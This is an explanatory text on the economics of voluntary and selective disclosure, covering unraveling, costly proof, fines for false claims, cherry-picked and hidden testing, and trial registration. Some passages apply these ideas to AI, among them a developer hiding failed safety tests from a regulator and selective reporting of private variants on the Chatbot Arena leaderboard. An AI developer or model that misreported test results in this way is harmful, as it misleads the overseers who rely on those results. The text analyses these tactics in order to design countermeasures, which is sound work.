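Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find a remedy that requires no proof. Untested sellers publicly spend 50 and buyers then pay them 50, so these sellers end up with nothing. A tested seller has no reason to copy them, since it would also end up with nothing and it can get a price equal to its true quality by disclosing. Buyers assume that a seller who neither discloses nor spends enough is worthless, so every tested seller discloses.

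Sellers would not want this equilibrium. With *p* at 0.75, the untested quarter would get zero instead of 33, and sellers overall would net an average of 37.5 instead of 50. Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that managers would naturally settle on it. The result is more useful as a warning that the partial silence in Dye's model depends on what else senders can do to set themselves apart.

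### When news arrives from outside

Jung and Kwon noticed that news about quality from someone other than the seller can expose earlier withholding. Suppose *p* is 0.75, a seller of quality 25 has kept quiet, and a consumer magazine unexpectedly reports that the heater's quality is below 30. Continued silence would now bring a price of 10, so the seller discloses its result to show that the heater is better than buyers fear. If the result is old, buyers also learn that the seller had been withholding it.

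The mere possibility of outside news changes behavior as well. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, add a financial analyst who may discover the same information as a firm's manager and always publishes it. The analyst finds it with probability *g*ᵢ if the manager is informed and *g*ᵤ if the manager is not. The effect on the manager depends on the ratio

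*m* = (1 − *g*ᵤ)/(1 − *g*ᵢ).

If *m* is above one, the analyst's silence suggests that the manager knows nothing, and the manager discloses less than without an analyst. If *m* is below one, the manager discloses more. Drilling results probably fit the first case, because an analyst can hardly learn them before the company does. News about competitors or regulation could fit either case.

In the heater market, suppose again that *p* is 0.75, and that a magazine uncovers two thirds of the results sellers have but learns nothing about untested heaters. Then *m* is 3. When the magazine prints nothing, a silent seller is more likely than before to have no result, so the threshold rises from 33 to 41 and sellers disclose less than they would without the magazine.

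Buyers are still better informed. Of every 100 sellers, about 10 now succeed in hiding a result, down from 25, and the average squared error in the price falls from about 370 to 286. Frenkel and colleagues prove that more analyst coverage always reduces this error. The sellers who stop disclosing have results close to the threshold, so the price after silence is nearly right for them anyway. The analyst also exposes very bad results that no seller would have volunteered.

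Stock market evidence is consistent with this. When firms lost analysts to brokerage mergers and closures, they issued more earnings guidance within a quarter, but this restored only part of the liquidity their shares had lost. Frenkel and colleagues infer that analysts mostly discover things managers already know. They also consider a manager who suffers reputational or legal harm if an analyst's report follows the manager's silence, and find that the prospect of this harm leads to more disclosure but never full disclosure.

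*Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (2024), by the same three economists, models a market that hears a report that may be accurate if the manager is informed but is pure noise if the manager is not. No single threshold can then be an equilibrium. Suppose sellers disclosed everything above 33. A rumor that a silent seller's heater is worth 35 would have to be false, because a seller who knew that would have disclosed it. The market would then think it more likely that the seller is untested, which raises the price. Sellers just above the threshold would therefore gain more from silence than those just below it, but a threshold equilibrium requires the opposite.

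Sellers with poor results never disclose, those with good results always do, and those in between disclose at random, with a probability that rises with the result. The cutoff below which sellers never disclose is higher than the threshold that would apply without rumors. In the limiting case where rumors about tested heaters are always true, every tested seller with a result below the average of 50 stays silent.

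### How the option to hide affects what the sender does

In the models so far, chance determines the sender's quality. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) instead let the sender choose a project, which the receiver does not observe. The sender may then obtain evidence of the outcome. In their example, with values multiplied by ten to match the scale here, a safe project is worth 40 for certain and a risky one is worth 0 or 60 with equal probability, so the safe project is better on average, by 40 to 30.

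Suppose the safe design is worth 40 and the risky design is equally likely to be worth 0 or 60. The sender gets evidence of the value 40 percent of the time and cares only about the price. If buyers expect the safe design, they pay 40 when the sender discloses nothing. A sender who secretly switches to the risky design can disclose a value of 60 and hide a value of 0, so its expected price is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50, or 44. The safe design therefore can't be the equilibrium choice. In the only equilibrium, the sender picks the risky design, buyers expect that, and the sender gets 30 on average. The sender would be better off if it could commit to never disclosing evidence.

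Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the sender's equilibrium payoff is at least half of what the best project would bring, except in a degenerate case where the sender cannot affect its payoff. The argument is short when the sender always picks the same project. A sender with evidence receives the higher of the project's outcome and the price it would get by staying silent, so its average payoff is at most the project's average outcome plus that price. Neither amount can exceed the equilibrium payoff, so the sender would switch to the best project if that project were worth more than twice the equilibrium payoff.

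The loss can be arbitrarily close to half the expected value of the best project. Suppose a long shot has a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 1. If the chance of getting evidence is also 1 in 100, there is an equilibrium in which the sender picks the long shot over a project worth 1.98 for certain. The worst-case loss is smaller when the sender cares partly about the true outcome. If a quarter of the sender's payoff depends on the outcome and the rest on what the receiver believes, the chosen project's expected value is at least 75 percent of the best project's. A sender who always has evidence picks the best project, because unraveling removes the option to hide.

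The bias reverses when only a rival can disclose, such as a challenger to an incumbent politician. The challenger publishes the bad outcomes of the incumbent's policies and withholds the good ones, so the incumbent becomes too cautious. The 50 percent floor no longer applies, and an incumbent who cares only about voters' beliefs can achieve almost none of what the best policy would have. If both can disclose, the direction of the bias depends on which is more likely to have evidence, and the incumbent picks the best policy when they are equally likely to have it.

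## When disclosure is costly or checks are unreliable

A seller may not disclose a heater's test result if proving it costs money, even when everyone knows the seller ran the test. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that such a cost stops unraveling partway. Verrecchia's model, in which a manager decides whether to tell investors what the firm is worth, became the standard one. It still assumes that anything a sender discloses is true. That assumption fails when checks are rare or inaccurate, and errors in the checks can themselves discourage disclosure.

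### A fixed cost of proof

Suppose proof costs the seller *c*, whatever the quality, and buyers know *c*. If sellers below a threshold *T* stay silent, buyers pay them *T*/2. The seller at the threshold is indifferent between that price and its true quality minus the cost, so

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

If proof costs 10, every seller with quality below 20 stays silent. Buyers pay silent sellers 10, which is also what a seller of quality 20 would have left after paying for proof.

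| Cost of disclosing | Threshold | Price after silence | Average spending per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The last column shows a pure loss to sellers as a group. The average price is still 50, so when disclosure costs 10, sellers keep only 42 on average. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Society may lose less than sellers do when the cost comes from trade secrets leaking to rivals, because the rivals benefit, but time spent on an audit is a loss to society too.

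Buyers can't tell whether a seller is silent because of cost or bad news. Sellers of quality 18 and quality 2 both get 10 if they stay silent. The first would prove its quality if proof were cheaper, while the second is happy with 10. Either could claim, at no cost, that proof was too expensive. *Verrecchia (1983)* describes traders who face this uncertainty about withheld information.

Buyers who know the cost of proof can at least be sure that a silent seller's heater is below 20. They can't be sure of this if costs differ between sellers and buyers can't observe them. Suppose half of all sellers can prove their quality for free and the other half must pay 40. Buyers then pay about 28 for a heater whose seller stays silent. Sellers with free proof withhold results below 28, while the others withhold results below 68. About one in five silent sellers has a heater better than 50.

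Jiang solves the model for firm values that follow a normal distribution. If *z* is the distance of the threshold from the average, in standard deviations, then

*z* + *φ*(*z*)/Φ(*z*) = *c*/*σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of firm value, and *φ* and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. About 13 percent of firms stay silent if disclosure costs half a standard deviation, and about 68 percent if it costs a whole one. Greater uncertainty about firms' values thus leads to more disclosure, because the same cost is smaller relative to what is at stake. In Dye's model, where silence comes from doubt about whether the firm has evidence, the variance has no effect on how often firms disclose.

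That difference is not a reliable way to tell the two explanations apart in data, because the prediction changes with the model. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a related result of Verrecchia's, in which more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it does the firm more harm. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, acknowledges that other researchers have defended models with the opposite prediction as equally sensible.

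### Certification, trade secrets and rivals

A constant cost fits certification best. Smith's example is a firm that has a good idea of its own carbon emissions but needs an auditor to convince the market. A constant cost may also fit trade secrets, when disclosure reveals a technique or strategy. Smith cites research on conference calls in which managers refused to answer questions about amounts, places and times, apparently to protect such information.

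Help to rivals is harder to represent by a single number, because rivals gain more from better news. News of strong demand may persuade competitors to expand, and an AI developer that warns of a dangerous capability may show its rivals that the capability is within reach. Suppose disclosure costs a seller 30 percent of its heater's value. A seller at any threshold *T* would keep 0.7*T* by disclosing and get only 0.5*T* by staying silent, so unraveling is complete. A fixed cost of 15, which is the same on average, would lead 30 percent of sellers to stay silent.

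Sellers with proportional costs end up with 35 on average, but they would have had 50 if they could all have agreed to say nothing. Verrecchia finds the same conflict in a model of two competing producers, only one of whom knows the state of demand. Once the informed producer learns the state of demand, full disclosure is its best policy if it wants a high share price, but it would have chosen in advance to disclose nothing.

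A firm that reveals a large technical lead may cause competitors to cut production, which gives it a reason to disclose to rivals as well as investors. Smith considers the most important distinction in such models to be whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its competitors. Jiang draws the simpler lesson that more competition means less disclosure. Verrecchia reports that this tends to hold in models of established rivals, while models of a firm facing possible entrants have produced the opposite result. A company that cites competition as its reason for silence may be right, but the theory doesn't establish this without facts about its rivals.

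A small disclosure cost can matter a great deal when outsiders also produce information. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies a bank that can prove the value of its assets before a regulator publishes a stress test. Investors withdraw their money unless they expect the assets to be worth enough. Without the test, every sound bank pays to prove its soundness. With a sufficiently precise test, the best banks stay silent to avoid the cost, because they expect an impressive result. If avoiding a run is worth 100 to a bank and disclosure costs 5, the bank stays silent once it is more than 95 percent sure that the test will prevent a run. Investors then think better of silent banks, which leads more good banks to stay silent, so a slight improvement in the test can cause disclosure to collapse.

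This finding holds only if banks decide before they see the test result. Quigley and Walther defend this assumption by arguing that investors react fast and audited evidence takes time to prepare. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find a similar danger with several senders. When disclosure is costly, an additional sender or better outside information can leave the receiver worse off.

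### How large a fine makes claims honest

Verrecchia notes that the assumption of truthful disclosure is weaker for forecasts, which are hard to check. Suppose instead that sellers can claim anything, and that buyers pay according to the claim. Afterwards, a check exposes a false claim with probability *d* and the seller pays a fine *F* to the state. For simplicity, *d* covers both detection and a finding against the seller. A seller who would gain *G* from lying is honest if

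*d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

If a seller gains 40 by lying and checks catch 20 percent of lies, the fine must be at least 200 to deter lying. If checks catch only 5 percent, it must be at least 800. A seller with only 100 to lose will lie unless checks catch at least 40 percent of lies.

The fine must be large enough to deter the most profitable lie. A flat fine is the same for a large exaggeration as for a small one, so a seller willing to risk it will exaggerate as much as buyers will believe. If a seller of quality 20 can pass for 100, the gain is 80 and the necessary fine doubles to 400. The examples below assume that no one can gain more than 40, perhaps because buyers would notice a larger exaggeration themselves.

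Now suppose the check also wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims. With a fine of 200, an honest seller expects to lose 10 per claim. This expected loss has the same effect as Verrecchia's disclosure cost. If everyone who speaks is honest, all sellers below 20 stay silent even though they could make true claims, because silence carries no risk of a fine.

As in the earlier example of mistaken findings, false alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest, so a fine of 200 is no longer enough. If *f* is the rate of false alarms, the condition becomes

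(*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*,

which requires a fine of about 267. The expected loss to an honest seller then rises to about 13, and the threshold to 27. The table shows the smallest fine that keeps sellers honest at different error rates, with *G* still at 40.

| Lies caught | True claims flagged | Fine needed | Honest seller's expected loss | Sellers silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 200 | 0 | none |
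| 20% | 5% | 267 | 13 | below 27 |
| 20% | 8% | 333 | 27 | below 53 |
| 20% | 10% | 400 | 40 | below 80 |
| 20% | 12% | 500 | 60 | all |
| 50% | 5% | 89 | 4 | below 9 |

A higher fine can make up for a poor check only by making honest speech more expensive. A better check allows a lower fine and produces more disclosure, so there seems to be a strong case for spending on accuracy first. This assumes the errors are a fixed property of the check, but a sender may be able to choose noisy evidence to escape a finding.

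Someone must also have a reason to run the checks. Suppose a conclusive check costs a buyer 4 and recovers an overcharge of 40 if the claim is false. Buyers will check only if at least one claim in ten is false, so they can't keep every seller honest by themselves, but a regulator can by committing to check a fixed share of claims. In *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (Yang 2024), the receiver can verify quality at a cost, but verification doesn't always succeed. The sender therefore considers both whether the receiver will accept the project and whether it will check when designing its disclosure.

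### Penalties that grow with the lie

Unlike a flat fine, the cost of lying in Kartik's model rises with the size of the lie, whether because fabricating the evidence takes more work or because penalties rise steeply with the exaggeration. The earlier example, in which the cost was 0.05 times the square of the exaggeration, assumed that buyers believed every claim. If buyers instead understand the sellers' incentives, Kartik's equations give the following outcome for the heater market.

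Most sellers exaggerate by almost 10 points. A seller of quality 50 spends about 5 to claim a quality of 60, and buyers subtract the extra 10. Sellers above roughly 84 all claim 100, and buyers pay each of them about 92. If the cost factor for lying falls from 0.05 to 0.01, only sellers below about 30 still reveal their quality, and everyone above that claims 100.

Kartik proves that some of this bunching remains however high the cost of lying, provided that the best type's least costly message is the truth. In earlier work with two co-authors, Kartik found that full revelation is possible at any positive lying cost if the scale has no upper limit, because there is then always a higher claim to make. So whether a test has a maximum score can affect how much people learn from its results.

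Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) point out that most such models take the cost of lying as given, and that deriving it would be an important contribution. This gap matters for the study of liability because courts and regulators help determine that cost and can get cases wrong.

### Catching lies without fining them

Detection can have some effect even without a fine, because buyers think less of a seller they catch lying. In the equilibrium that Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas focus on in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), the worst senders pretend to be among the best, while middling senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. The best senders also tell the truth, but receivers discount their claims because liars make the same ones.

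If buyers catch one lie in five, the model predicts that heater sellers with quality below 47 claim qualities between 53 and 100. Sellers above 47 tell the truth, and those up to 53 get full value, but those above 53 get only 53. A seller caught lying gets about 24. If buyers catch half of all lies, the cutoffs move to 40 and 60, and if they catch 80 percent, to 25 and 75. Lie detection alone therefore improves on babbling, but a large share of sellers still lie even when buyers catch most lies.

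Ivan Balbuzanov's *Lies and Consequences* (2019) shows that even a small chance of catching lies can make full revelation possible when the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. This result does not carry over to heater sellers, who all want the highest price.

Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies senders whose preferences barely depend on what they know. A shop assistant who earns the same commission on two heaters might tell customers which one suits them, having no reason to mislead. But a slight private preference for one heater, which customers can't observe, is enough to make this communication break down. A mild aversion to lying restores it only in simple cases, such as when the sender lies in just one situation. Weakly verified disclosure, in which the sender may be vague but has a slight reason to avoid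 falsehood, restores it in many more. Even a weak check may therefore be useful if it lets the sender be vague.

### Certifiers who choose what to reveal

A certifier can replace an unreliable check with an accurate one, but it has its own interests. Alessandro Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considers a monopoly certifier that tests perfectly and announces in advance its fee and what it will reveal.

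Suppose the certifier reveals a heater's exact quality. Its fee then acts as the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, and sellers whose quality is below twice the fee won't pay it. The certifier earns the most by charging 25. Half the sellers buy at that fee, so it earns 12.5 per seller in the market. If it reveals only whether a heater's quality is above 50, buyers pay 75 for heaters that pass and 25 for the rest. The half of sellers whose heaters pass will pay a fee of up to 50, so the certifier earns 25 per seller in the market.

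The certifier earns the most by revealing nothing about the heaters' quality. It charges every seller 50 for a certificate that any heater can get. Buyers pay 50 for a certified heater and nothing for an uncertified one, so every seller buys the certificate and keeps no profit.

Lizzeri's extreme result depends on a monopoly certifier and on buyers who assume the worst about any uncertified heater. In other markets the certifier may set a minimum standard, and competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. The result still shows that accurate tests can produce uninformative reports, a problem that also arises with auditors of AI developers.

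### What each side must know about the errors

The honesty condition requires only a lower bound on the detection rate. If there are no false alarms and everyone knows that checks catch at least 20 percent of lies, a fine of 200 removes a gain of 40 from lying, whatever the exact rate. Sellers must believe the bound, and buyers must know that sellers believe it.

Most of the other results depend on both sides knowing the actual numbers. Dziuda and Salas's buyers use the detection rate to discount high claims, and Balbuzanov also assumes that both sides know this rate. In Kartik's model, everything except the sender's type is common knowledge, including the cost of lying, which buyers need to discount claims correctly. Lizzeri's certifier makes no errors, but buyers must know its disclosure rule.

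False alarms also affect how buyers should interpret silence. Suppose the fine is 267 and checks flag 5 percent of true claims, but buyers think checks never flag true claims. Buyers will then pay nothing after silence, since they see no innocent reason for it. But sellers whose heaters are worth less than about 13 stay silent because the expected fine for an honest claim exceeds the heater's value. Buyers therefore undervalue these heaters, which are worth almost 7 on average.

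Buyers' overestimating how often checks catch lies does more damage than their underestimating it. Suppose a lie brings a seller 40 and the fine is 200. Buyers who think that checks catch one lie in five expect a lie to cost the seller 40 in fines, which cancels the gain, so they believe what sellers claim. If the true rate is one in ten and sellers know it, they expect to pay only 20, so they lie and buyers overpay. Sellers are likely to have the better estimate, since they know which of their own false claims went undetected.

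## Showing only the favorable results

A seller who has run ten tests on a heater can show buyers the six that the heater passed and leave out the four that it failed. Economists call this selective disclosure. The seller isn't lying, because every result it shows is real. But unlike a seller who stays silent, it gives buyers evidence that they may take for the whole record, and a court may treat that as a half-truth. Shin (1994) observed in *News Management and the Value of Firms* that economists had mostly studied informed parties who lie, although many manage the release of news without lying.

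In Dye's model the seller has at most one result, so buyers only have to ask whether it exists. With several results, they also have to work out how the seller chose which ones to show. This is much easier if they know how many results there were.

### Counting the missing results

If buyers know that the seller ran ten tests, and the seller can show any of them for free, unraveling works as before. A seller with six passes shows all six, and buyers count the other four as failures, so the seller gains nothing by leaving them out.

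The seller gains from selection when buyers can't tell a hidden failure from a test that never took place. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) introduced a model of this problem, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) sets it out again. A firm has a known number of projects, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. When the manager has to report, some projects are still unfinished. The manager knows each project's outcome with probability *θ* and can prove any outcome they know.

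Full disclosure can't be an equilibrium here. If investors believed that reports were complete, a manager with a failed project would leave it out, and investors would value it as an unfinished one. Shin focuses instead on an equilibrium in which managers report every success and no failures, which he calls the sanitization strategy. Investors then give each unreported project a probability of success of

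*q* = *r*(1 − *θ*)/(1 − *θr*).

Suppose a firm has ten projects, *r* and *θ* are both one half, and the manager reports four successes. Each of the other six projects has a one-in-three chance of success, so investors expect six successes in all. They would expect seven if they thought the manager was hiding nothing, and four if they counted every unreported project as a failure. When *θ* is 1, investors know the manager has seen every outcome, so *q* falls to zero and they again count unreported projects as failures.

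Investors in Shin's model know how many projects there are, but *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) sets no upper limit on the amount of evidence. For example, a new hedge fund trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors, who don't know when that trial period began. The manager can cut off poor early results and present a shorter record. However long a record investors see, the real one may be longer, so they always remain somewhat suspicious.

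A sender with enough data can also make a selection look like a complete record. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the sender does about as well as it can by claiming a better state than the true one and showing data with the pattern that state would produce. Suppose safe AI systems pass a test 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 30 percent. The developer of a dangerous system could run 300 tests, pass about 90, and publish those 90 passes with only 10 of the failures, which matches the pass rate of a safe system. The paper also finds that better evidence partly offsets the problem, if some outcomes are much more likely in one state than in another.

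The published failures make the record more believable. Dziuda (2011), in *Strategic argumentation*, finds that biased experts do the same when advising someone who is choosing between two options. An honest adviser would rarely have arguments on one side only, so a biased adviser mentions some drawbacks of the option it favors to seem honest. The listener understands this and gives those drawbacks no weight. An earlier version, *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006), adds that a listener who suspects bias may do better with a less informed adviser, because it is easier to guess how many arguments that adviser is holding back.

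### Testing until something passes

The sender often decides how much evidence to produce. In the same test as before, safe systems pass 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 30 percent. Suppose a regulator considers a system equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the developer announces a single test and the system passes, the regulator's belief that it is safe rises from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent.

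Suppose the developer can run ten tests in private and show one result. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least once. A dangerous one fails all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, which is about 3 percent, so its developer has a pass to show 97 percent of the time. A regulator who sees a pass should therefore put the probability that the system is safe at 1/(1 + 0.97), or about 51 percent.

| Hidden tests | Dangerous systems with a pass to show | Belief in safety after one pass |
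|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

A regulator who doesn't know about the other nine tests will still be 75 percent confident that the system is safe. But about 93 percent of safe systems would pass at least eight of the ten tests, compared with fewer than 0.2 percent of dangerous ones, so a regulator who saw all ten results, including at least eight passes, could be over 99 percent sure.

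A regulator who can't see how many tests a developer ran can require more passes. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) shows why this may work when each test costs the developer something. Suppose approval is worth as much to the developer as ten tests cost, and a dangerous system needs 3.3 tests on average to produce a pass. If one pass is enough for approval, the developer of a dangerous system will keep testing until it gets one, so the pass proves nothing. If the regulator requires five passes, a developer that knows its system is dangerous expects to need about 17 tests and doesn't start. A developer with a safe system expects to need fewer than six, so testing is still worthwhile.

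The separation is less clean in Felgenhauer and Schulte's own model, where the sender starts out knowing no more than the receiver and learns from its own test results. Some senders with a bad product get lucky early, and some with a good one give up after a few failures. Still, a set of favorable results is convincing only if some senders would have given up before collecting it. If tests are free, nobody gives up, and no number of favorable results can persuade the receiver.

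The same evidence is less convincing when the party presenting it has more to gain. If approval is worth the cost of 100 tests, the regulator in the example has to ask for more than 30 passes. A small environmental group with less at stake can therefore be more persuasive than a large firm with identical evidence. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that cheaper computing has had a similar effect on economists, who now need more robustness checks to convince an editor. Articles in *Econometrica* averaged 19 pages in 1985 and 37 in 2009, and the appendix grew from about 6 percent of the article to 21 percent.

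### When there is room for only a few results

If the regulator's form had room for only 20 results, the developer with 100 tests could not persuade the regulator at all, because the developer of a dangerous system would also fill the form with favorable results. Such limits are common, since advertisements are short and readers get tired.

But a larger pool of results to choose from doesn't always leave the receiver worse informed. Fishman and Hagerty showed this in 1990 for a sender who can show only one result, which is either good or bad. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that a larger pool has two effects. Senders with bad products are more likely to have a good result to show, which makes good results less convincing. But a bad result becomes stronger evidence of a bad product, because the sender had more results to choose from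 and still had no good one to show.

If safe systems pass a hard test 30 percent of the time and dangerous ones 5 percent, a regulator who sees one randomly chosen result and approves only after a pass makes the right decision 62.5 percent of the time. If developers instead show the best of five results, 83 percent of those with safe systems can show a pass, compared with only 23 percent of those with dangerous ones, so the regulator is right 80 percent of the time. With the best of 50, nearly every developer can show a pass, and the regulator is right only 54 percent of the time.

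Selection can also help a buyer who expects it. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, study sellers who can mention only one of two product features. Suppose each feature of a heater has a rating from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and the heater's value is the sum of the two. A buyer who sees a randomly chosen rating of 80 expects a total of 130. A buyer who knows that the seller always shows the better feature expects 120, since the other rating must lie between 0 and 80. Knowing that the hidden rating can't exceed the one shown halves the average squared error of the buyer's estimate, from 833 to 417. A buyer who doesn't expect selection will overestimate the heater's value on average, but Hoffmann and colleagues find that selection sometimes leads even these buyers to make better choices.

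### An experiment with colored urns

Farina and colleagues tested how well 414 students at Columbia and New York University handled selected evidence. In each of 30 rounds, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls lettered A to D. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were A's and 10 percent were D's, and in the yellow urn these proportions were reversed. A sender saw the urn's color and a random draw of balls, and could show a receiver some of those balls. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this estimate was, and receivers did better the more accurate it was. Everyone saw the full draw after each round.

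The researchers varied how many balls the sender drew and how many it could show, and both players knew these numbers. They measured communication by the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess, where 1 means perfect guesses and 0 means guesses unrelated to the color. The table gives results for the last 15 rounds.

| Balls the sender can show | Balls drawn | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
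|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

When senders could show every ball they drew, they withheld about a third. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed at least 95 percent of the number allowed, but chose the best ones. Over half the senders did exactly what the theory predicts in at least 80 percent of rounds.

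Receivers partly understood this. Their average guess after seeing a single A was 0.82 when the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 when it had drawn 50. If every sender had shown its best ball, an A picked from 50 would have carried almost no information, and the right guess would have been 0.50. Actual senders were somewhat more informative, but guesses in this version of the game were still about 10 percentage points too high on average.

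Receivers misjudged withheld and selected evidence by about the same amount. Selection did more damage overall because receivers encountered it more often. They saw selected evidence in nearly every round when there was something to select from, but met withheld evidence only about a third of the time when there wasn't. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors by assuming that a fixed share of receivers take what they see at face value and infer nothing from what they don't see. This is close to the naivety that Jin and colleagues found in receivers' guesses after silence. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a similar result from an experiment in which the sender could disclose up to two attributes. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing second attribute, but receivers were not.

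Unexpectedly, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people with true evidence. They made up 9 percent of the senders who chose three balls from ten, and earned about 32 points a round, compared with 60 for those who followed the theory. Their behavior helps explain why receivers learned more than predicted from one ball chosen out of 50. Relying on such scruples would be unwise when a company's revenue depends on the result.

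Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show the full number of items allowed would do little against selection, because senders already do so. In theory, letting senders show more items always helps. In the experiment, letting them show three balls instead of one helped a great deal when they had ten to choose from, but not when they had 50.

### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

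Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the site let a few developers privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of their preferred version. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

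Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. The highest of several scores is therefore too high on average, even if every score is unbiased. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

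The margin of error on the identical copies' scores was about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the best of 27 copies would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest a larger gain when the variants differ, but the reported gains are hard to reconcile, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. The simulations also show that a developer whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival by submitting several variants when the rival submits only one.

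Some of this gain is real. Developers usually finish with several candidate models, and one that publishes the users' favorite may be giving them a better product. If users keep voting after the model is published, the effect of luck on its score should gradually fade, while the effect of real quality remains. This defense fails if the developer releases a different version from the one it tested, and Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that the two were the same. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, but their tests with identical models are simple enough for others to repeat.

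Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Even without full publication, readers could use the limit to judge how heavily to discount the best score.

### Registering tests in advance

Registration means that the sender announces a test before running it. The receiver can then count the missing results, as buyers can when they know that the seller ran ten tests. In the ten-test example, a developer that registered all ten and then showed a single pass would convince the regulator that its system was dangerous. Registration is easy to enforce on a leaderboard, where every test goes through the operator, but much harder to enforce for tests that a company runs on its own premises.

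Drug trials are one case where registration covers only some tests. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) describe how companies register some trials with the US drug regulator but can run others after approval without registering them. The law still requires companies to report the results, but they don't always comply. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in which only 40.9 percent of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

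Unregistered follow-up trials can undermine a registered one. Suppose doctors avoid a drug if they put the chance that it is good below one third, prescribe it cautiously if they put the chance between one third and two thirds, and prescribe it widely above that. If the registered trial leads them to put the chance at one half, the company can run a decisive second trial in secret and publish it only if the drug turns out to be good. Doctors who anticipate this will take the absence of a published second trial as a bad sign, even when the company never ran one. The problem doesn't arise if the registered trial raises the chance to three quarters, because doctors will already prescribe the drug widely and more good news would not change that.

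A known limit on further testing also solves the problem. If doctors know that the company could run at most two more trials, it can run and publish both to prove that it is hiding nothing else. This works even if the trials are uninformative. Dai and colleagues find that the sender loses out only when the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender could run.

In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, Lou (2023) examines a weaker rule, under which a sender that reveals one result must also reveal every earlier one but can still hide later ones. Lou finds that essentially all information is revealed in equilibrium, because the sender chooses tests that leave it no reason to keep testing in secret.

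Lou's main example also gives a reason not to make all testing observable. A professor wants a raise from a dean, who thinks the professor's research has a 20 percent chance of being good. The dean will give a small raise if that estimate reaches 40 percent and a large one if it reaches 80 percent. If the dean can observe all testing, the professor chooses a lenient test that all good research and three eighths of bad research would pass. A pass brings the estimate to 40 percent, just enough for a small raise, so the dean gains nothing from the test. If the professor could run more tests in secret, the dean would no longer trust that pass. The professor would then do best with a strict test that all good research but only one sixteenth of bad research would pass. A pass on that test brings the estimate to 80 percent.

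*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies product safety when the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the party running the tests. It finds that hidden testing can leave both sides better off than observable testing. An earlier version finds that the decision maker does at least as well with hidden testing as with observable testing if the two sides' preferences are far enough apart.

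These results depend on the receiver fully expecting hidden tests, but most receivers in the urn experiment did not. They also depend on the sender being free to decide what to test and when to stop. If a regulator requires registration and also sets the test and the number of runs, the developer can't choose a lenient test or hide failures.

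## Liability for staying silent

A seller with a bad test result can stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test. One remedy is to penalize withholding, which can affect disclosure in two opposite ways. Under the deterrence effect, sellers disclose more because they fear the penalty. The insurance effect arises when the money goes to buyers as compensation. Buyers then pay more when a seller stays silent, because they expect to recover part of any loss, and the higher price makes silence more attractive.

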